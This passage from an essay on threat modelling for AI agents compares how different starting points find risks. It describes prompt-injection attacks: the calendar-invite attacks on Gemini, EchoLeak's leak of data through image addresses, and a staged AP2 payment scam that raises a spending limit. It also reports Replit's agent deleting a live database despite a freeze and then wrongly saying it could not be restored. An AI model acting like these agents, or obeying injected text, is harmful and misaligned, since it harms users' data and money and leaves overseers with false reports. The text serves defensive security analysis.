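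In this method, "likely" means easy to carry out. An attack that any graduate could prepare in a day would be "very likely" even if nobody had a reason to attempt it. Nassi and colleagues mention people with motives, such as a burglar or a jealous spouse, but motive isn't one of the six factors. Thirteen of the 14 scenarios also have the same likelihood. Only phishing differs, because the user has to type something in. The final ranking is therefore almost entirely a ranking by impact, which doesn't require the six factors.

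Nassi and colleagues still showed that these attacks worked on a widely used product and needed no special equipment, which no one could have learned from a list of permissions. They were arguing against a common view in the industry that such attacks were difficult and the risk low.

Their estimate of the remaining risk is less reliable. They assume that, with five safeguards in place, an attacker would need deep expertise in AI, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. The average then falls to 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17, just below 1.2, the upper limit for "unlikely", and no risk is higher than medium. Making any one factor one point easier for the attacker would raise the average to 1.33 and return the six most serious risks to high.

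Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and responded by asking users for confirmation more often, handling links more strictly and improving its detection of injected text. These measures partly overlap with the safeguards in the paper. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported that the security company Miggo had also used a calendar invitation to access private meeting details, this time with carefully worded ordinary language. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research said the method worked despite the changes Google made after the earlier attack. Google has since blocked this method too. An analyst who had entered "unlikely" in 2025 would have had to revise the entry within months.

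### Can success rates supply the likelihood?

Measured success rates look like a better basis for estimating risk than a scale from 0 to 3. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

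Suppose the shop expects 50 independent attempts a year. If each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 22%, and if each has an 8.5% chance, it is 99%. The 30% in the refund example falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that almost any guess would. The comparison still shows that the choice of model matters a great deal, which neither the inventory nor the attack surface metric would have shown.

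The same model can also have very different success rates in different settings. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. The support agent works in neither setting, so the shop can't copy a number from the list.

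The success rate for one attempt is also not enough to calculate the effect of persistence. If attempts at 17.8% were independent, eight would be enough to reach 79%, but in Anthropic's test it took about 200. Attacks probably failed almost every time on some tasks and succeeded immediately on others. An attacker with plenty of time and a mailbox to target will look for a task where attacks succeed.

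Attempts on different companies aren't independent either. In the competition, some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours tested, and across several families of models. If one member of Leo's online group finds such a strategy, the shop might go from no successful attacks in six months to several in a weekend. A yearly average would hide this, and the limit of 50 refunds a day would matter more.

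Attackers also adapt to defences. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tested 12 published defences against attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the adaptive attackers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A group of 500 human testers competing for $20,000 defeated all 12. A low success rate for a fixed set of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop future ones.

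Gray Swan deals with this by repeating the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Models have also been improving. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. A shop that uses these rates should take them from the newest round and expect to replace them within a few months.

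Even a perfectly accurate, current success rate would leave out the other half of NIST's likelihood, which is how often anyone tries. Competitors try because there is a prize, so their results can't be used to estimate how many people will attack a lamp shop. The shop's own limits also affect how many people try. A €20 refund cap would reduce the harm from each success and give Leo a reason to go elsewhere, so impact and likelihood aren't independent.

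The shop can gradually replace its guess about refunds with a record. Each month, an employee can investigate 100 random refunds, count those based on false claims, and compare the loss with the cost of a lower cap. The count will miss lies that nobody can disprove, but it will reflect the shop's own model and customers. The shop can't build such a record for the deletion of its database, because the first deletion would already be the loss it wants to prevent. For that risk, the analyst should assume that a determined attacker will eventually get an instruction past the model, and make sure the agent has no token that can delete the database.

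## Does the starting point change what is found?

NIST warns that the starting point can bias the results. Researchers have tested for this by having several teams analyse the same system from different starting points and comparing what they find. They have used systems such as truck software and drones, but there seems to be no published experiment of this kind on an AI agent. Most of the participants were students.

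### Ranking assets before looking for threats

The closest thing to a test of asset-first analysis is a comparison of STRIDE, Microsoft's six-category checklist, with a variant called eSTRIDE. Teams using either method start with a data flow diagram. A STRIDE team then checks the diagram one element at a time and ranks the threats at the end. An eSTRIDE team first marks the assets on the diagram and rates the importance of each asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability. It then traces only the assets with at least one high rating, from source to destination, and looks only for threats to the properties it rated high. It doesn't rank the threats afterwards.

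For software that a driver installs on a truck's control unit through a phone app, preventing alteration is very important, and keeping outsiders from reading it is much less so. An eSTRIDE team would therefore trace the software from the company's repository to the truck, looking for ways to tamper with it or to impersonate one of the systems involved, but not for ways to read it. At the shop, customers' home addresses would get a high rating for confidentiality, so the team would trace them from the database through the agent to outgoing mail and to the URLs the agent requests.

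In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), two teams at a vehicle manufacturer analysed that truck update. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. The researchers accepted 12 of the STRIDE threats and all 13 of the eSTRIDE threats. Nobody could judge whether the other 15 STRIDE entries were right, because they described neither a realistic attack nor a specific weakness. One of them read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked."

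A longer paper with the same main title, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, adds two teams that analysed a test simulator at a company developing self-driving technology. The longer paper counts the 15 vague entries as false positives, so the first STRIDE team's share of correct threats is 44% there and 100% in the shorter paper, although the team's list is the same. The last row below is calculated from the published figures.

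| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Self-driving firm, STRIDE | Self-driving firm, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 | 52 | 46 |
| Judged correct | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High priority | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| High-priority threats per hour | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

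The two methods produced correct threats at about the same rate, but the eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority ones, though no sooner. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team spent most of its first working day on the diagram and the assets, while the STRIDE team found three of its four high-priority threats that day. A team that expects to be interrupted after an hour or two might therefore do better with STRIDE.

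The lists also had little in common. The two teams at the truck maker found 19 correct threats between them, but only 6 were on both lists. At the self-driving firm, the two teams found 58, with 14 on both lists. Across both companies, about three quarters of the correct threats appeared on only one of the two teams' lists.

eSTRIDE missed some important threats. At the self-driving firm, the two teams together found 17 different high-priority threats, and the eSTRIDE team missed 2 of them. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team missed none of the high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found. One of the STRIDE team's vague entries there corresponded to a high-priority threat that the eSTRIDE team had described properly, so part of the gap between the teams came from how carefully they recorded threats.

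### How much four teams can show

Tuma and colleagues report no significance tests, which is reasonable with four teams. If the methods were equally good and each company's result were a coin toss, eSTRIDE would still do better at both companies one time in four. Individual threats can't be counted as a larger sample, because one perceptive team member could account for half a team's list.

The truck maker's eSTRIDE team also had an extra member, a trainee, and worked over an hour longer than the other team. Extra time can't explain the result at the self-driving firm, where the eSTRIDE team finished before the other team. The paper counts 15 participants, including two students who only observed. It describes the truck maker's staff as experts, and most had security training, but five of the seven had never taken part in a threat analysis.

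The most serious concern is that some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE, and the lead author decided which threats were correct and how important they were. The researchers acknowledge the risk of bias and checked doubtful cases with people at the companies. In a stricter test, outsiders would have rated the threats without knowing which team had found them.

Both teams had a model of the system, and the comparison was between ranking the assets before the search and ranking the threats after it. So even if the result holds, it doesn't show that an asset list alone is better than a model. The result supports Shostack's view that assets help a team decide what to look for in a diagram, though it also suggests the team should decide this early. For the shop, that would mean drawing the ten data flows, then marking home addresses and refunds on them before anyone opens a checklist.

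An early ranking can also be wrong. When the STRIDE teams ranked their own threats at the end, the researchers agreed with 73% of the rankings at the truck maker but only 32% at the self-driving firm, where the staff had little security background and often rated threats too high. A shop owner would probably rank threats no better than that staff did. Under eSTRIDE, a low rating removes an asset from the search, so the shop would be safer rating doubtful assets high, even though the analysis would take longer.

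### The Software Engineering Institute's trial

A much larger trial compared STRIDE with two ways of starting from attackers. The Software Engineering Institute, which developed OCTAVE, ran it in 2015 and 2016 with more than 250 people, from beginners to professionals. According to *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018), each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another and applied it to a second. The systems were an aircraft maintenance program and a drone. Researchers compared the teams' results with a set of threat types that professionals had identified.

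| Method | Teams | Coverage of threat types | False positives | Consistency between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Incomplete | Few | Low |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost complete | Many | Low |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | A limited subset | Few | Highest |

Whichever method they used, teams missed at least half of the valid threats. Some types of threat did not appear on any list from teams using a particular method. This study supports NIST's warning better than the truck study does, because it involved dozens of teams and the types they missed varied with the method.

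The coverage column seems to combine the findings of all the teams that used a method. Security Cards had the most teams, which could explain some of its advantage. If every team had a 10% chance of noticing a certain threat, whatever its method, at least one of 13 teams would notice it 75% of the time, and at least one of 23 teams 91% of the time. A shop has one team, so it should care more about what a typical team finds.

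"False positive" is also too harsh a label for some of the extra threats. Mead notes that a threat type outside the professionals' set might be mistaken or merely unusual. Scoring a method against a list that experts wrote counts any threat they overlooked as an error. The former partner looking for a customer's new address could easily have been counted this way, since the attacker lists that Shostack collected left out family members.

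High consistency shows that a method is repeatable, but not that its list of risks is complete. Three employees who each wrote a profile of a refund fraudster would probably agree about most of what he might do, and all three would miss a mix-up between two customers with the same surname.

The trial was also somewhat unfair to STRIDE because it concentrated on the early stages of a project. Mead says STRIDE is meant for slightly later, when a team can draw the data flows. The shop's agent is already running, so STRIDE wouldn't have that disadvantage there. The trial included no asset-centric method and no catalogue of attacks on AI.

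The institute responded by combining methods. In its hybrid, people brainstorm with the cards, turn the results into attacker profiles, and discard profiles that are unlikely or have no realistic way to attack. The institute tried the hybrid on a real, medium-sized project but tailored it to what the managers wanted, so the trial didn't support a general conclusion. Mead (2021), in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, summarizes the earlier research as showing that no single method is best.

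Other experiments have compared attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal, with misuse cases, which start from the things a system does and look for ways to abuse each one. In an experiment with 63 students, participants identified more threats with attack trees, but nobody checked whether the threats were correct. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) report in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* that a study with practitioners found a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant. Starting from the attacker's goal may therefore help people list more threats, which doesn't always make the list better.

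### What students miss with a checklist

A fixed checklist did not remove the differences between teams in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, for which Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 students over three years. All the students used STRIDE on an online publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams, and each team chose to analyze either the whole system or one part of it.

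About 81% of the threats an average team listed were correct, but the team found only 36% of the threats it should have found. It found 1.8 an hour, not counting the time spent writing them up. The researchers counted the misses against STRIDE's own threat library, which had about 60 entries that applied to the system. An average team therefore overlooked nearly 40 threats that were in the material it had been taught to use. The students found the steps easy or moderately difficult, and the researchers suspected that the students had no idea how much they were missing.

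This weakens the case for catalogues a little, because an analyst can miss a threat in a system even when the catalogue lists it. The researchers thought the number of entries had overwhelmed the students, since denial of service alone had 20. OWASP's ten entries for agents are far easier to get through, but each is broader and leaves the analyst more to work out.

Three of the ten teams analysed the same part of the system, the one that serves readers and advertisers. Although they had the same method, training and documents, they found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats. The highest count was three and a half times the lowest, a wider gap than the one between STRIDE and eSTRIDE at either company. The team with 53 had five members and the team with 15 had three, which may explain some of the difference. Spending more hours on the task didn't bring more correct threats.

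In the third year, Scandariato and colleagues saw something closer to a change of starting point. Four teams wrote security requirements for login and access, and later analysed the same system with STRIDE. In the requirements, they wrote rules about which role could create, request or update which information, much like an inventory of permissions, but none of the rules mentioned deletion. The teams assumed that users would log in somehow, and they didn't consider that someone might exploit a working function to get around the rules.

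After STRIDE, the same teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and a way for customers to verify that they had reached the real site. They also asked for a second layer of protection in case an access rule failed. Some of the new requirements were too close to technical design. No group took a second look without STRIDE, and people usually improve a document when they return to it, so STRIDE may not explain all of the additions. The earlier omissions are still relevant, because an employee who lists what the shop's agent may "read" and "send" could forget deletion just as easily.

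### Small differences need many teams

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) shows how hard it is to measure a modest difference. Forty-five students worked in 22 teams, divided into two groups. Both groups began by drawing a data flow diagram of a home monitoring system, so the experiment didn't compare two starting points. One group then went through the diagram element by element, and the other interaction by interaction.

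| | By element (12 teams) | By interaction (10 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats, average | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Lowest and highest | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Correct threats per hour | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Share of listed threats that were correct | 40% | 43% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers also tested whether the methods were equivalent, and couldn't establish that either. In the original experiment, with 110 students, the difference went the other way, with the element-by-element teams slightly ahead.

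A common rule of thumb gives the number of teams that such an experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

teams per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ difference²

The variance, which measures how widely the teams' results are spread, was about 12 in the replication. To detect a difference of 0.6 correct threats, Mbaka and Tuma would have needed roughly 530 teams in each group. To detect a doubling, from 5.3 to 10.6, they would have needed only about seven in each group. If the spread is similar, the claim that eSTRIDE doubles the number of high-priority threats could therefore probably be tested with about fourteen teams in an afternoon.

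### Comparisons with AI

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, come closest to a comparison on agents. They studied the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's rules for letting a shopping agent pay on a person's behalf. They used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats across the stages of a payment and five ways of deploying the protocol. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to do a STRIDE analysis. STRIDE-GPT fully or partly covered 32 of the 48 threats and found no others.

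The 16 threats it missed may show that STRIDE is too general for agents, as Huang argued when he introduced MAESTRO. They may also reflect the researchers' detailed study of the protocol, since their own list was the standard for comparison. A language model also decided which threats matched. To separate the effect of the framework from that of the effort, somebody would have to give the same model the same documents and have it work once with STRIDE and once with MAESTRO.

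Other recent studies vary something other than the starting point. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, had language models sort threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, though not consistently enough to be reliable. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) compares two kinds of diagram, with 12 students using one and 14 the other. In 2024, Mbaka and Tuma ran a pilot with 41 students on whether a diagram or a chatbot's advice helps people tell real threats from bogus ones. They used GPT-3.5, so the pilot is weak evidence about current models.

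*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) offers the most useful idea for a future experiment. It compares tools on applications deliberately built with known flaws, so the answers don't depend on what a panel of experts thought of. A researcher could build a copy of the shop with an administrator token on the wiki, a false refund rule in the agent's memory, an overnight delay in reporting refunds, and two customers with the same surname. Seven teams could start from an inventory, seven from OWASP's list, seven from attacker profiles, and seven from a diagram.

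The flaws would have to be chosen carefully, because the token is easier to find from the inventory and the delay is easier to find from the diagram. Language models could repeat the experiment hundreds of times at little cost, but similar flaws might have appeared in their training data, and their results wouldn't show what an employee would find in an afternoon.

### Three cases

Without such an experiment, one could look at agents that have already gone wrong and ask which risks an analysis from each starting point would have listed beforehand.

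Researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in June 2025. Copilot could read a user's files and mail, including email from strangers. The attack didn't require Copilot to have permission to send anything. The attacker's email led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with private data in the image's web address. The user's browser then passed the data on when it loaded the image. The browser accepted images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward the request. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected.

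An inventory of what the agent can touch would have listed the private data and the email from strangers. It would probably have missed the route by which data could leave, because loading an image isn't one of the agent's permissions. Threat catalogues already covered instructions hidden in content, and researchers had shown that images could be used to leak data from other products. An analyst who diagrammed the system with the browser as a separate part would have seen the route.

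In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which could run commands on the live database. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to. Replit responded by separating the development and live databases and adding a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything.

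This is the strongest case for the inventory. One row, "can delete the live database", would have identified the worst outcome without anyone having to predict why the agent might do it. That would have worked only if someone had listed "delete", which the four student teams forgot. OWASP's list for language models already had an entry on giving a model too much power to act. An analyst who started with attackers would have found nothing unless they counted the agent as an insider. An STPA analyst would have asked when a delete command is unsafe, and then what enforced the freeze. Nothing enforced it, because the freeze was only text in the agent's input.

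**The $80 camera.** Researchers staged this one, so nobody lost any money. Aviv and colleagues published it in August 2026 as one of five demonstrations for AP2. A user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 and then leaves it to complete the purchase. The agent may draft the payment authorisation that the user signs, and may later pay within its limits. The attack has three steps:

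1. An update to the instructions of a second agent, which checks the authorisation against the user's request, lets it accept exceptions that seem justified.
2. The merchant's catalogue says that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom".
3. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee, so the shopping agent drafts an authorisation for up to $80, payable to anyone.

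The user sees no warning and approves it, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature is valid. The main remedy is a fixed rule outside the model that rejects any maximum above the user's own limit, along with a screen that shows the user the exact maximum.

An inventory would have correctly recorded that the agent can spend only what the user authorises. But the agent also drafts the authorisation, so the merchant could influence the spending limit. The shop's €200 cap is safer because the payment system sets it. Thinking about attackers works well here because a merchant who wants more money is easy to imagine.

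| Starting point | EchoLeak | Replit | The $80 camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets and permissions | Partly: the private data, but not the way out | Yes, if the list includes deletion | Partly: the limit, but not who drafts it |
| Threat catalogue | Yes: instructions hidden in content | Yes: too much power to act | Mostly: the merchant's text and tool, but perhaps not the weakened check |
| Likely attackers | Partly: a spy who can send email, but not the method | No, unless the agent counts as an insider | Yes: a dishonest merchant |
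| Model of the system | Yes, if it includes the browser | Yes: nothing enforces the freeze | Yes: the merchant's text affects the limit |

### Hindsight and missing cases

The table makes every starting point look better than it is, because it was filled in with hindsight. Anyone who knows how EchoLeak worked will remember to draw the browser, and anyone who has read about Replit will write "delete". The model of the system does best partly because it is the easiest of the four to adjust afterwards. An analyst in early 2025 would have had to choose what to draw without knowing which arrow would matter.

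An analysis can also list a threat that nobody acts on. Suppose the shop's four analyses produce 80 entries and it has the money to deal with ten. If the agent then deletes the database and this was entry 47, the analysis did predict it. A method that listed every imaginable disaster would get a "yes" in every column, because the entries that never led to anything aren't counted. A fairer test is whether the threat would have been among the first ten. The Replit deletion probably would have been, since losing a live database is one of the worst things that can happen to a small company. The image in EchoLeak is much less likely to have been among them.

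The public cases are a skewed sample, with too many clever attacks and dramatic deletions and too few mundane mistakes. EchoLeak became public because researchers were looking for prompt injection, and researchers were also behind the four attacks on agents that Constantin reported in July 2026. The Replit incident became public because the customer had a large audience and wrote about it as it happened. A company that mistakenly sends one customer's address to another may never notice, and has good reason not to announce it if it does.

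This also affects the catalogues, which use public incidents as evidence. If researchers mostly look for prompt injection, the catalogues will describe it in detail, analysts who use them will find more of it, and the next edition will have more examples. A catalogue's success at listing famous incidents is therefore weak evidence of how well it covers incidents that never became famous, though this doesn't make prompt injection any less dangerous.

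The shop can collect better evidence with little work. Before the agent's next major update, one employee could list risks using the inventory while a colleague lists them using OWASP's entries, without seeing each other's work. They would date both lists and put them away. Six months later, they would review the complaints, the wrong refunds and the odd requests in the logs, and count how many of these problems were on each list and how many were on neither. One shop's count would be limited evidence, but it would include the surname mix-ups.
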